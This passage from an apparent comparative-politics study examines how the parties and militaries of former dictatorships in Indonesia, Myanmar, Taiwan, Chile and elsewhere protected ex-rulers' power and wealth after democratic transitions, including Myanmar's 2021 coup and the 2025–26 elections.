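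The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Many of the 864 Indonesians held appointed seats, which reforms cut in 1999 and abolished in 2004, whereas the Filipinos had all won elections. The method also counts only people who returned to the national legislature, so the Indonesian figure would leave out a general who founded a party and became president.

### The generals' parties

The second wave of departures from Golkar was much more successful. The people who led it had the assets that ordinary legislators lacked.

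| Party | Leading figure | Earlier position | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party (2001) | Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono | The armed forces' head of political affairs in 1998 | 20.9% (2009) |
| Hanura (2006) | Wiranto | Armed forces commander in 1998; Golkar's candidate in 2004 | 5.3% (2014) |
| Gerindra (2008) | Prabowo Subianto | Special forces commander; sought Golkar's nomination in 2004 | 13.2% (2024) |
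| NasDem (2011) | Surya Paloh | Media owner; lost the contest for Golkar's chair in 2009 | 9.7% (2024) |

Paloh owned a television channel and Prabowo's brother was a billionaire, so the registration rules that kept legislators without money from founding parties were no great obstacle to either man. The rules limited splits from Golkar to those led by wealthy, well-known politicians.

Suharto's name alone attracted much less support. In 2004 a small party led by one of his generals put forward his eldest daughter, Tutut, for president and won 2.1 percent of the vote. His son Tommy led another party to the same share in 2019. His daughter Titiek sought to become Golkar's chair in 2017, but according to The Jakarta Post's *Golkar at a crossroad* (2017), electing her would have destroyed what credibility the party had left. She later joined Gerindra and won a seat in 2024.

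Prabowo is Titiek's former husband. The army discharged him in 1998 after a panel of officers examined his part in the kidnapping of democracy activists, 13 of whom are still missing. No court has tried him. He lost the presidential elections of 2014 and 2019, then became Jokowi's defence minister. In February 2024 he ran with Jokowi's son as his running mate and won with 58.6 percent of the vote. He took office that October.

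Prabowo's victory does not change Indonesia's place in Loxton's count, because he founded Gerindra ten years after Suharto fell, too late for it to qualify as a successor party. Loxton and Power's newer concept has no such time limit and fits Indonesia better, since the current president came from Suharto's army and family but won office through a new party.

Similarly, in the Philippines, Marcos's son won the presidency in 2022 through a party other than the KBL. Tyson and Nawawi call this pattern "dynastic regime recovery", in which old elites try to regain power and protect their wealth, partly by changing how people talk about the past.

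Golkar backed Prabowo in 2024 and has more seats than his own party, but he does not strictly need it. Seven of the eight parties in parliament support him, with 470 of the 580 seats, and he would still have 368 without Golkar. This may be why the party is so eager to please him. In late November 2026, Bahlil said Golkar was ready to keep supporting Prabowo if he wanted to stay in office, according to Ilham (2026), in *Bahlil Pastikan Golkar Solid Dukung Prabowo*.

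Some of Suharto's institutions may also return. Under Suharto, the assembly issued binding state policy guidelines every five years. Prabowo supports reviving them, and The Jakarta Post's *PPHN Prabowo's green light for Soeharto's ghost* (2026) described the plan as almost settled.

### What happened to Suharto and his family

In November 1998 the MPR passed a decree that called for action against corruption by officials and their cronies, and it named Suharto. Habibie's attorney general dropped the investigation the following year, citing a lack of evidence. Wahid's government reopened it, put Suharto under house arrest, and in August 2000 charged him with misusing about $570 million from charities he controlled.

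Judges dismissed the case within weeks because doctors had found Suharto too ill to stand trial. Prosecutors formally dropped the charges in 2006 for the same reason, and he died in January 2008, aged 86. No court ever tried him over the killings of 1965–66, in which soldiers and militias murdered at least half a million suspected communists.

Only one of Suharto's children has served a long prison sentence. His son Tommy was convicted of corruption in 2000 and went into hiding, and gunmen killed the judge who had sentenced him. In 2002 a court sentenced Tommy to 15 years for ordering the murder, but he was free by late 2006. The Supreme Court had overturned the corruption verdict long before then. Suharto's half-brother Probosutedjo also went to prison, for stealing from a reforestation fund.

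The family appears to have kept most of its money. In 2004 Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, made a rough estimate that Suharto had embezzled between $15 billion and $35 billion. In a civil case, the courts ordered his Supersemar Foundation, officially a scholarship charity, to repay nearly $260 million. By 2024 it had paid about $15.5 million, or 6 percent, according to BenarNews' *Families of rights abuse victims condemn proposal to name Suharto Indonesian hero* (2024). The state also took over a theme park that a family foundation had run, and in 2021 it seized land from Tommy's car company over old debts.

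Golkar was still defending Suharto long after his death. On 18 September 2024, its members in the MPR asked the assembly to remove his name from the 1998 graft decree, and a joint meeting agreed five days later, according to VOI's *The Elimination Of Suharto's Name In The MPR TAP* (2024). Loasana and Indra (2024), in *Rights defenders, victims decry MPR’s removal of Soeharto from graft decree*, reported that the party's faction leader had cited the 2006 decision to drop the charges against Suharto. The assembly's speaker, Bambang Soesatyo, also of Golkar, gave Suharto's death as the reason. Bambang has since joined Prabowo's advisory council, according to CNN Indonesia's *Bamsoet Jadi Wantimpres, Bahlil Bicara soal Pengganti di DPR* (2026).

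On 10 November 2025, Prabowo declared Suharto a national hero despite protests by activists and victims' families (Reuters, *Indonesia grants national hero status to late strongman President Suharto*, 2025). More than 80 public figures had signed a letter against it (Human Rights Watch, *Indonesia’s President Declares Late Dictator Soeharto a ‘National Hero’*, 2025). Tutut and her brother Bambang Trihatmodjo accepted the honour on his behalf (Suhenda and Indra, *Indonesia President Prabowo honours late strongman Soeharto, raising fears of authoritarian resurgence*, 2025).

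The Cabinet Secretariat's announcement, *President Prabowo Confers National Hero Title to Ten National Figures* (2025), praised Suharto for developing the economy and reducing poverty. The other nine people honoured that day included Wahid, whose government had charged Suharto, and Marsinah, a labour activist whom unknown killers murdered in 1993, while Suharto was in power.

### Which route protects rulers better

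Suharto got little from either route. Doctors, cautious judges and unwilling prosecutors kept him out of prison, while Golkar's new leaders told voters that they had broken with him. A ruler who wants his party to defend him needs a hold over it, such as money it depends on or allies who control its nominations. Suharto lost his hold when Akbar abolished the board of patrons.

Golkar was much more useful to the middle ranks of the regime. Politicians with no money or fame of their own could stay in parliament and share in government, and most of their political careers would have ended if they had dispersed. People with money and fame gained more by leaving. They could win the presidency, which no Golkar chairman has done, and did not have to share control of their parties.

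Scattering across several parties protects the elite as a whole, since some of its members will be on the winning side whoever wins. But it takes a long time to help a fallen ruler, and nobody can promise him that help in advance. Loxton and Power therefore doubt that it would encourage other dictators to leave power, as a strong and united successor party might.

They also expect scattering to damage democracy more. More of the old officials survive and bring habits such as trading favours for votes into every party, and voters can no longer tell which party stands for the old regime. However, they cite a study of Ukraine by Lucan Way, which found that the old elite there was so fragmented that it had trouble restoring a dictatorship.

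Indonesian elections show that voting against an old elite can become hard once its members scatter across several parties. In 1999 voters could punish the dictatorship by deserting one party, Golkar, whose vote share fell by more than two-thirds. By 2009 each of the three presidential tickets included a retired general from Suharto's army. In 2024 each of the three tickets had the support of at least one party founded by such a general or by a former Golkar politician. Many voters knew about Prabowo's past and chose him anyway, so confusion cannot explain his victory. But voters who wanted a president with no obligations to the old elite had no such candidate.

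## Keeping the army behind the party: Myanmar's USDP

Golkar had to fight the 1999 election without the soldiers and civil servants who had supported it under Suharto. Myanmar's generals arranged for their party to keep the army's help. They founded the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) in 2010, under their own constitution, which gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament. The party needed only about a third of the remaining seats to choose the president together with the army. It won enough in 2010, when the main opposition party did not run, but fell far short in 2015 and 2020. The army took power back in February 2021.

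### From mass association to party

The generals had already seen a regime party lose a free election. In 1990, the National Unity Party, heir to the country's former ruling party, won 21 percent of the vote but only 10 of 485 seats. The National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won 392 seats. The junta ignored the result and stayed in power for another two decades.

In 1993 the junta set up the Union Solidarity and Development Association, with its own chairman, Senior General Than Shwe, as patron. Officials enrolled civil servants, teachers and whole classes of schoolchildren, and the association eventually claimed about 24 million members, roughly half the population. It also supplied crowds for rallies and thugs to attack the opposition.

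In April 2010 the prime minister, Thein Sein, and more than 20 other ministers gave up their military commissions and applied to register the USDP. The association dissolved that July and handed its offices and property to the new party. In Loxton's terms, the party inherited an organisation and money, but hardly any brand that voters liked. In 2015 it won about 6 million votes, a quarter of the membership the association had claimed. That membership was a poor guide to how many would vote for the party in secret, because it included people who could not safely refuse to join.

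### What the army kept

The junta's constitutional convention first met in 1993 and finished in 2007. Most of the country voted on the text in May 2008, a week after a cyclone had killed more than 100,000 people, and the authorities announced that 92 percent of voters had approved it. One of the state's permanent objectives under the constitution is for the army to take part in "the National political leadership role of the State", according to the English translation in Constitute Project's *Myanmar 2008* (2008).

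The commander-in-chief names 110 of the 440 members of the lower house and 56 of the 224 in the upper house. He also nominates the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, who can remain serving officers. The home ministry runs the police. The army manages all its own affairs and has its own courts.

Amending the constitution requires the votes of more than 75 percent of all members of parliament. Elected members hold 498 of the 664 seats, exactly 75 percent, so they would fall one vote short even if they all agreed. The most important provisions, including those on the army's seats, also need the approval of more than half of all eligible voters in a referendum.

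The army can normally count on six of the 11 votes on the National Defence and Security Council, whoever wins the election. Five are those of the commander-in-chief, his deputy and the three ministers he nominates. The president and the two vice-presidents also sit on the council, and the army's members of parliament choose one of those three. The council must approve the choice of commander-in-chief, so an elected president cannot install a commander the army opposes.

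The constitution also forbids any proceedings against members of the old junta for acts done "in the execution of their respective duties". In a national emergency, the president can transfer all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief. Chile's holdover constitution had equivalents for most of these protections, but no procedure for giving all state power back to the army.

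### How many seats the party needed

Myanmar's parliament elects the president. The elected members of each house nominate one candidate, and the army's appointees in both houses jointly nominate a third. All 664 members then vote, and the two losing candidates become vice-presidents.

A majority of the 664 votes is 333. The army has 166, so the USDP needed 167 of the 498 elected seats, or 33.5 percent, to be certain of victory. It did not have to control either house, because its members could vote for the army's candidate. Opponents without army support needed 333 of the 498, or 67 percent.

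The voting system made the party's target much harder to reach than it looks. The junta, officially the State Peace and Development Council, set the rules for the lower house in *The Pyithu Hluttaw Election Law* (2010), issued that March. The generals kept single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, even though that system had nearly wiped out their party in 1990. Chile's planners faced a similar problem and designed their districts for a movement with about 40 percent of the vote. Myanmar's generals either expected to win outright or relied on controlling who could run.

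### The elections of 2010, 2015 and 2020

The election commission cancelled voting in some conflict areas each time, so the number of seats the party needed was always slightly below 167.

| Election | USDP's lower-house vote | USDP's seats, both houses | Seats it needed alongside the army | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 57% | 388 of 493 | 164 | Chose the president alone |
| 2015 | 28% | 41 of 491 | 163 | 122 short |
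| 2020 | about 22% | 33 of 476 | 156 | 123 short |

The NLD boycotted the 2010 election because the junta's laws would have forced it to expel Suu Kyi and other members serving sentences. Opposition parties that did run accused the authorities of adding fraudulent advance votes to the count. The new parliament chose Thein Sein as president. He released political prisoners, relaxed censorship and persuaded the NLD to register. In by-elections in April 2012, the NLD won 43 of the 45 seats at stake.

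The USDP had more than three years to act on that very clear warning. Parliament debated proportional representation in 2014, but the lower house decided to keep single-member districts. Under a proportional system, the party would have won about 137 seats with its 28 percent of the vote in 2015. The party and the army together would still have been 26 seats short of choosing a president, a gap that allies among the smaller ethnic parties might have closed. In 2020 they would have been about 51 short.

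The party was also quarrelling with the army. Shwe Mann, a former general who chaired the USDP and was speaker of the lower house, had begun to cooperate with Suu Kyi. In June 2015 he allowed a vote on lowering the threshold for constitutional amendments from 75 to 70 percent, but the army's members in parliament blocked the change. He then reportedly turned away many of the retired officers whom the army wanted as candidates. One night that August, security forces surrounded the party's headquarters, and Thein Sein's allies removed Shwe Mann as chairman.

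The generals accepted their defeat in November 2015. They could do so safely because they kept their seats, ministries and veto. When parliament chose the president in March 2016, the army's candidate, the retired general Myint Swe, received 213 votes, 207 of them from the army and the USDP. The NLD's Htin Kyaw won the presidency with 360 votes, and Myint Swe became a vice-president.

The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons were foreign citizens. Within a week of taking office, the NLD used an ordinary law to create the post of state counsellor for her, and she ran the government from that post. The army's members of parliament objected, but they could veto only constitutional amendments. In 2018 the NLD also moved the department that staffs local government from the army-run home ministry to a civilian one.

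### Why the army took power back

By 2020 the generals had learned that the USDP could not win elections for them. Its first defeat by the NLD might have reflected Suu Kyi's popularity after decades of military rule. But the second came after five years in which her government had disappointed many ethnic minorities, which suggested that the USDP would lose for as long as the NLD could compete. The army could still protect itself from constitutional change, but it had no prospect of choosing a president.

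On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. The army said it had found more than 10 million irregularities in the voter lists. Observers reported flaws in the election, but none that could account for the result. Even if a court had given the USDP 100 of the NLD's seats, the USDP would still have been 23 short of what it needed. The emergency clause applies to attempts to seize sovereignty by "insurgency, violence and wrongful forcible means", and a disputed voter list does not seem to fit that description.

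Many observers attribute the coup to the ambition of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. He was due to retire that July, when he turned 65, and had hoped to become president. A USDP with 156 seats could have made him president lawfully. Soon after the coup, the junta removed the age limit for his post, and he has since become president, which supports this explanation. However, it does not explain why his colleagues went along with him, since several could have expected promotion if he had retired.

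Others think the army was defending its position as an institution, including the business interests of its conglomerates. In March 2020 the NLD had proposed cutting the army's share of seats in steps, from 25 to 5 percent. The army's members voted that down, and they could still block amendments after the 2020 election, when the NLD's 396 seats made up only 62 percent of parliament. But the NLD had already used its majority to get round the constitution without amending it, by creating the post of state counsellor, and the generals faced five more years of that majority.

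A breakdown in relations between the NLD and the military also contributed. The NLD's presidents had never convened the security council, the one body where the generals could outvote them, and last-minute talks over the election failed. The generals also seem to have expected much less resistance than they met.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not clearly distinguish between them. Each involves the party's failure at the polls. If the USDP had won 156 seats, Min Aung Hlaing could have become president, and the army could have had a friendly government, without a coup.

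The constitution also made the takeover easier to carry out, because it reserved a vice-presidency for a nominee of the army's members. Only a president can declare a national emergency. Win Myint later told a court that two officers had pressed him to resign on health grounds and that he had refused. After his arrest, the army's vice-president, Myint Swe, assumed the presidency, the Burmese broadcaster DVB reported. He declared an emergency and transferred power to Min Aung Hlaing.

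The generals soon stopped following their own constitution. Under it, an emergency lasts one year, and the authorities may "normally" extend it twice by six months, with two more extensions possible once parliament's term has expired. The junta extended it seven times, until July 2025. Myint Swe gave up his duties because of illness in 2024, and Min Aung Hlaing became acting president as well. Myint Swe died in August 2025, according to The Star's *Myanmar's junta-picked figurehead president dies* (2025).

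The army took power easily but has struggled to keep it. Its coup set off a civil war that has killed many thousands of people, and the army has lost control of much of the country. It now relies on conscripts to fill its ranks.

### Than Shwe in retirement

Than Shwe is the best evidence that the arrangement could protect a ruler. He had led the junta since 1992 and gave up power in March 2011, at 78. No court has charged him since, including during the five years of NLD government. The immunity clause would have been very hard to remove because the NLD needed the army's votes to amend it.

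Than Shwe also had good reason to fear his fellow officers. In 2002 his own junta had put the former dictator Ne Win under house arrest, where he died that December. When Than Shwe left, he divided his powers between two men. Thein Sein got the presidency, and The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet, notes that command of the army went to Min Aung Hlaing, who was about 20 years younger than Than Shwe. Min Aung Hlaing was young enough that he could stay in the post for a long time.

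Than Shwe also met opposition leader Suu Kyi in December 2015, a month after her election victory, and his grandson reported that he had accepted her as the country's future leader. A senior Chinese Communist Party official visited his home in 2017, according to The Irrawaddy, and Than Shwe met China's foreign minister in August 2024. When he fell ill at 88, doctors treated him in the VIP section of a military hospital, according to Burma News International's *Than Shwe hospitalized with an unspecified illness*.

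Than Shwe's family has been less secure. The authorities under Min Aung Hlaing imprisoned his son-in-law (Mizzima 2025). Than Shwe voted from home on 27 December 2025, but official media published no photographs of him voting, although they had widely shared pictures of the old generals voting in 2020. Toe Zaw Latt, of the Independent Press Council of Myanmar, suggested that the former leaders might not approve of Min Aung Hlaing's conduct.

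We cannot tell from Than Shwe's case which protection mattered most. The army stayed strong throughout, and Suu Kyi repeatedly said that she did not want revenge. The USDP probably contributed very little, because it had only 41 members of parliament during the years when the NLD could have moved against him, while the army had 166 as well as military force. His safety is weak evidence that a successor party protects a former ruler, since the intact army may have provided it.

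### The election of 2025–26 and the fight over the party

The next time the generals held an election, they made sure the USDP would win. The authorities dissolved more than 40 parties, including the NLD, and kept its leaders in prison. Suu Kyi had received sentences totalling 33 years on charges that her supporters call a sham, according to OPB's *Myanmar attempts to rehabilitate image with Suu Kyi move* (2026). The junta also introduced proportional representation for some upper-house seats.

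Voting took place on 28 December 2025 and on 11 and 25 January 2026. Fighting prevented voting in many areas, and only 263 of the 330 elected seats in the lower house were at stake. The USDP won about 340 of some 420 elected seats across the two houses. Together with the army's 166 seats, that came to about 86 percent of parliament, enough to choose a president or amend most of the constitution. Official turnout was about 55 percent, well below that in 2020. Since the NLD could not run, the result does not show how much support the USDP has gained or lost since 2020.

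Min Aung Hlaing handed over command of the army on 30 March 2026 and took office as president on 10 April. In July he promised special elections for 2027 in 102 townships where fighting had prevented voting, as ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026) reported. Lawmakers elected in 2020 still maintain a rival parliamentary committee, which the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global association of parliaments, recognises as the legitimate one.

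Giving up command weakened Min Aung Hlaing's position in relation to the party. The USDP's roughly 340 seats are a majority even in a parliament that includes the army's members, so it could now choose a president without the army. Its chairman, Khin Yi, a former police chief, is also speaker of the lower house, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Regime Forms Parliamentary Body to Rival Opposition CRPH*. In early September, Aung Zay and Sa Tun Aung (2026) reported in *Myanmar military proxy USDP postpones congress amid leadership rivalry* that a leadership dispute had forced the party to postpone its congress, and that Min Aung Hlaing was trying to tighten his grip on the party.

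The congress met on 19 and 20 September. Min Aung Hlaing joined the party, but delegates kept Khin Yi as chairman, according to DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026). The party's spokesman denied rumours that the president had tried to replace Khin Yi, but did not say what position, if any, the president now held. A source quoted by Radio Free Asia (2026) described hard bargaining between the party and Aung Lin Dwe, the speaker of the combined parliament.

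The constitution forbids a president from taking part in his party's activities, so Min Aung Hlaing could not have run the USDP openly. Thein Sein faced the same rule after 2011. Shwe Mann succeeded him as chairman, but Thein Sein's allies later removed him with the help of security forces. A ruler who moves from the army to the presidency has to leave both the army and the party to others, who may develop ambitions of their own.

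### Whether the USDP was ever a successor party

The USDP easily meets Loxton's condition about founders, since a prime minister and his cabinet founded it. It has more difficulty meeting the condition that a party operate after a transition to democracy. From 2010 to 2015 it governed under the junta's rules, after an election that the main opposition did not contest, so in those years it was the ruling party of a softened dictatorship.

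The case for calling the USDP an authoritarian successor party is strongest for the years from 2016 to early 2021. The party had lost a competitive election, handed over the government and gone into opposition. With 28 and then 22 percent of the vote, it would also count as "prominent". But the elected government did not control the army or the police, and it could not change the constitution without the army's consent. Reserved powers alone do not disqualify a country, since Loxton counted Chile as a democracy when it had unelected senators and independent commanders, but Myanmar's reserved powers went much further. It is reasonable to call the USDP a borderline successor party in this period, provided the label does not imply that the army had left politics.

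Since the coup, the USDP has again been the civilian partner of a dictatorship. Its 2025–26 election victory resembles those of Mexico's PRI before 2000 and does not count as a democratic return to power. Loxton's list covers transitions only up to 2010, so Myanmar is in neither his group of 47 countries nor his group of 36.

### Powers that protect and powers that let the army return

The earlier calculations for an invented dictator show why the generals were willing to leave and why they came back. When he had an 80 percent chance of surviving in office because of his party, staying was worth 40 to him and leaving 22.8.

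Suppose he can also try to take power back if his party loses, again with an 80 percent chance of success. Losing an election is now worth 40 instead of −2, because he can respond with a coup. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48, which is more than staying. So he hands over power willingly and attempts a coup whenever his party loses, which he expects to happen 60 percent of the time.

A designer can change this by making a coup less likely to succeed or a defeat less painful. A coup that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 300*p* − 200 to the ruler, which exceeds the −2 he expects from losing when *p* is above 66 percent. If he is certain to be safe after a defeat, losing is worth 20, and a coup becomes attractive only when *p* is above about 73 percent. Safety therefore makes a coup less attractive, but in this example it does not stop a ruler who is confident that his soldiers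 will obey.

Myanmar's constitution gave the generals two kinds of power that negotiators can separate. The immunity clause and the veto over amendments protected the generals without letting them govern. The emergency clause, the majority on the security council and control of the police helped them take over. A negotiator could concede most of the protections and still insist that only elected members of parliament can approve an emergency, and that the army's nominee can never declare one as acting president.

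One serious objection is that Myanmar's army seized power in 1962 and 1988 without a clause that allowed it, so better drafting would not have taken away Min Aung Hlaing's ability to do the same. It might have made some officers hesitate, and it would have denied the junta a legal argument. Another serious objection is that Than Shwe might have refused to leave without these powers, in which case Myanmar would have lost the freest decade it had known since 1962.

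Negotiators who cannot avoid granting such powers can try to set dates for them to end. Indonesia had phased out its army's reserved seats by 2004, while its generals were founding parties and learning to win votes. Myanmar's constitution sets no such dates, and the NLD's plan to reduce the army's seats in stages needed the votes of the officers who held them. Negotiators have to secure a timetable in the original bargain, while the rulers still want something in return. The party also needs an electoral system that gives it a fair number of seats when it loses, or the army will have little reason to let the powers expire.

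## Securing money as well as votes

Myanmar's army kept its income despite losing two elections because it owned two of the country's largest business groups. Property is one of the main things rulers expect to lose when they leave power, and a party that spends years in opposition can do little to replace it. Outgoing rulers have kept money through party-owned businesses, through army-owned companies, and by turning state firms into private property for themselves and their friends.

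### The KMT's businesses

Commentators once described Taiwan's KMT as the island's sixth-largest conglomerate. Some of its wealth was property it took over from the Japanese colonial government, which lost the island in 1945. An official committee later billed the party NT$865 million for 458 of these properties, which it no longer held (Taipei Times, 2017). The party acquired more property during the decades of martial law. Taiwan's Constitutional Court concluded in 2020 that the KMT had used its dominance to obtain property in ways that only looked legal (Taipei Times, 2020).

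The KMT's businesses reduced the damage of losing an election. A ruling party that depends on state money has to dismiss its organisers when it loses office, but the KMT could keep paying them from company profits. The money belonged to the party rather than to any one leader, which gave ambitious members a reason to stay, although it did not stop James Soong from running as an independent in 2000.

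At first the KMT's seats in the legislature protected its property. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won the presidency in 2000 and proposed a law to recover party assets, but the KMT and its allies controlled the legislature and blocked it. In 2016 the DPP won the presidency and its first legislative majority, and the legislature passed the law that July. The law presumes that a party's property is ill-gotten unless it came from sources such as membership dues, donations or public subsidies, so the party has to prove otherwise.

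That November the new committee gave the KMT 30 days to hand over its shares in two investment firms, Central Investment and Hsinyutai. The party also had to start paying the government rent for its own headquarters (Taipei Times, 2016). Three weeks later a court suspended the transfer because, its spokesman said, the state might sell the shares, lose the case and then owe the KMT a large sum (Taipei Times, 2016).

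The KMT did not lose its final appeal over the firms until January 2024. Even then, there was no procedure for transferring the shares to the state, and two related lawsuits were still open, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The committee's other claims have had mixed results:

| Property | Committee's claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the two investment firms | NT$15.6 billion (about US$500 million) | KMT lost its final appeal in January 2024 |
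| 458 former Japanese properties | NT$865 million | KMT refused to pay in 2017 and said it would sue |
| Old party headquarters, which the KMT sold in 2006 | NT$1.14 billion | KMT lost in 2021, but won in the same court in August 2024 |
| Chunghsing Estate, the site of a party training institute | NT$3.2 billion | KMT won a final ruling in July 2026 |

The committee can claim the value of property that a party has already sold only if the party originally got it for nothing or for far less than the market price. The Chunghsing land met neither condition, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT wins legal battle over NT$3.2 billion party asset penalty* (2026). The ruling on the old headquarters could still be appealed when the Taipei Times (2024) reported it.

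The KMT had tried to get rid of some of its businesses before anyone could seize them. Prosecutors accused Ma Ying-jeou, a former party chairman, and several others of selling these companies too cheaply, at a loss of more than NT$7.2 billion (TVBS). The Taiwan High Court acquitted Ma in December 2025, 19 years after a DPP chairman first brought the complaint (Focus Taiwan).

Critics also suspect the KMT of placing money with friendly organisations. The Chinese Women's League, which had close ties to the party, held NT$38.1 billion, according to Hioe (2024), while the party reported assets of NT$18.1 billion in 2017. The committee froze the league's assets in 2018.

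The KMT kept its main businesses for almost thirty years after martial law ended, by which time most of the leaders who made the transition had died. Its companies were tied up in court cases in 2024, when it became the largest party in the legislature, so by then it could evidently compete without them. The money probably mattered most in the first years after 2000, when the party had lost the presidency for the first time and might have broken up.

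### Companies owned by the army

Myanmar's junta founded Myanma Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL) in 1990, officially to support the welfare of soldiers and veterans. It gave the company monopolies, preferential access to foreign contracts and a tax exemption that lasted until 2011. By 2020 MEHL had more than 50 subsidiaries in businesses from banking to jade, according to Amnesty International's *Military Ltd* (2020). Its sister company, the Myanmar Economic Corporation (MEC), began as a state firm in 1997. Human Rights Watch's *How Myanmar's Armed Forces Fund Atrocities* (2019) reports that a UN inquiry found the two companies together owned at least 120 businesses.

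MEHL's foreign partners usually supplied the money and ran the business, while MEHL supplied its connections. At the Letpadaung copper mine, a Chinese company invested almost US$1 billion. MEHL received 19 percent of the profits in return for providing the mining rights and removing the people living on the land. An ordinary investor could not have offered these services, so part of MEHL's value would disappear if the army lost its power over officials and land.

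MEHL's ownership moved further from the state as civilians approached power. The defence ministry and its procurement directorate held a special class of shares until 2016, the year the NLD took office. MEHL then transferred those shares to its other shareholders. In 2020 it had 381,636 individual owners, all serving or retired soldiers, and 1,803 institutional owners, mostly army units. The institutional owners held about a third of the shares.

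Amnesty International also obtained a confidential shareholder report, which lists nearly 108 billion kyats in dividends between 1990 and 2011, including 95 billion for army units. Amnesty converts the total to about US$18 billion, using the official exchange rate of roughly 6 kyats to the dollar. This far overstates what the money could buy. At 1,000 kyats to the dollar, which is close to the black-market rate for much of the 2000s, the total is about US$108 million. At that rate, Min Aung Hlaing's dividend for 2010–11 falls from US$250,000 to about US$1,500.

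Formal dividends on this scale gave army units some money that parliament did not control, but they cannot have persuaded many generals to retire. Senior officers presumably had better ways to profit from the army's businesses, such as contracts for relatives. McCarthy's *Military Capitalism in Myanmar* (2019) found that few veterans got more than a small share of MEHL's profits, and that the ordinary state pension mattered more to most of them. Soldiers also bought shares under varying degrees of pressure, so part of the company's cash came from their government pay.

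The shares did help to keep soldiers in line. MEHL limited how many each rank could own, and in the army's Western Command officers held an average of 416, compared with 36 for other ranks. The shareholder report also lists 35 people who had lost their dividends for reasons such as desertion or imprisonment. One was an intelligence officer who had defected to the United States.

The generals also sold state property on a large scale as they prepared to hand over. Ford, Gillan and Thein (2016), in *From Cronyism to Oligarchy*, report that the government privatised 560 enterprises between 2008 and mid-2011, compared with 222 in the previous 13 years. Almost half of the 560 were fuel stations. The government sold small firms by proper tender but handed many of the most valuable assets to chosen buyers. MEHL received the state shipping line and a port terminal in Yangon. A businessman told the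 researchers that about eight companies had bought roughly 80 percent of the assets for sale. Some observers thought the generals needed money for the 2010 campaign. Because the generals had already made sure of winning the election, Ford and colleagues find it more convincing that they wanted to place assets with their associates while nobody could stop them.

Both companies survived five years of NLD government. After the coup, Western governments imposed sanctions on them, and the Japanese brewer Kirin, whose joint ventures with MEHL had supplied about 80 percent of the country's beer, sold its share and left. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/926* (2026) still describes both as property of the armed forces. It lists Aung Lin Dwe, now speaker of the combined parliament, as a director of MEHL.

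Army companies can make it easier for soldiers to hand over government, since they keep an income whoever wins the election. But that income also lets them ignore the new government more easily, because civilians cannot discipline them by cutting the budget. McCarthy concludes that the businesses entrench the army's independence from civilian oversight. In 2021 the generals had these business interests to protect, and the businesses supplied some of the means to do so.

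Turkey's OYAK is less of a threat to civilian control because it works more like a pension fund. Turkey created it by law in 1961, the year after a coup. Officers pay in a tenth of their salary, the fund invests the money, and they receive a payment when they retire. It became a partner in Renault's Turkish car factory and in 2006 bought control of the country's largest steelmaker. Its money belongs to many ordinary officers, so a government that seized it would be taking their savings, and no government has done so. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government greatly reduced the army's political power from the 2000s onwards but let the fund keep operating. But having OYAK did not stop Turkish commanders from forcing out elected governments in 1971 and 1980.

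### State firms in private hands

Pinochet's government sold many state companies in its last years. González, Prem and Urzúa (2020), in *The Privatization Origins of Political Corporations*, used balance sheets, sale prices and the names of buyers to identify which companies had been sold below market value to buyers close to the regime. Before the sales, these companies were similar to the others in debt and performance but differed in size, which the researchers adjusted for.

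Investors valued these connections, as share prices showed when Pinochet lost the 1988 plebiscite. The day after the vote, shares in the cheaply sold companies fell by about eight percentage points relative to the others, after adjusting for wider market movements. In the regime's last two years, the same companies had also begun to borrow more from state banks, but not from other banks.

The owners then built new political ties. Under democracy, the cheaply sold companies were 25 percentage points more likely than the others to employ politicians, and by 2005 they were 40 points more likely to employ someone from the new government. They were also 31 points more likely to finance campaigns, and González and colleagues found that they gave to candidates on both the left and the right. Funding both sides left the owners with much less need of a successor party.

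A well-known example is SQM, a mining and fertiliser company that came under the control of Julio Ponce Lerou, then Pinochet's son-in-law. He was still its chairman in 2015, when prosecutors were investigating its illegal payments to politicians of nearly every party. The constitution had at first protected the privatisations from investigation, but by 2015 the owners' own connections were probably doing more to protect them.

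In the Soviet bloc, officials often became owners without a plan from the top. State firms had no private owner to watch over them, and the reforms of the late 1980s gave their managers more freedom. Managers in Poland and Hungary set up private companies and moved their state firms' best assets or contracts into them. In Russia, the mass privatisation of 1992–94 then made much of this kind of takeover legal. Most firms chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51 percent of the voting shares at low prices, and managers usually ended up in control.

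Snegovaya argues in *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began* that the old elites took the most lucrative assets and positions, and that no real transition to democracy took place. If she is right, Russia's elite kept its wealth after the regime fell, but did not accept democracy in exchange.

The chance to own a factory must have made the end of communism less frightening to many managers and younger officials. It offered much less to the elderly members of the Politburo, who had neither the time nor the business contacts to benefit. Most of them lost their positions, while their subordinates became rich. Whether privatisation can pay for a ruler's own exit therefore depends on who will hold the shares.

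### Former officials on company boards

In *The Fate of Former Authoritarian Elites Under Democracy*, Albertus (2019) studied more systematically which former officials do well. He traced the most senior members of outgoing regimes across Latin America from 1900 to 2015 and recorded whether they returned to political office, joined the board of a state-owned or major private company, or were punished. Including board seats is useful because a study of politicians alone would count a former minister who runs a bank as having lost his influence.

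Officials whose regime left a holdover constitution were more likely to regain political or economic power and less likely to face punishment. The link was strongest for national positions, where there was the most to gain. Former officials with more political capital of their own also fared better. Albertus used the same general method as in his work with Menaldo on the fate of dictators, so the same doubts about cause and effect apply.

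Chile has one of the region's best-known constitutions held over from a dictatorship, but its company boards changed a great deal. *The Value of Political Capital* (González and Prem 2018) follows the board members of the country's largest firms. Pinochet's military and civilian collaborators had joined these boards towards the end of the dictatorship and were paid more than other members. After the transition, the firms removed them and their pay advantage disappeared.

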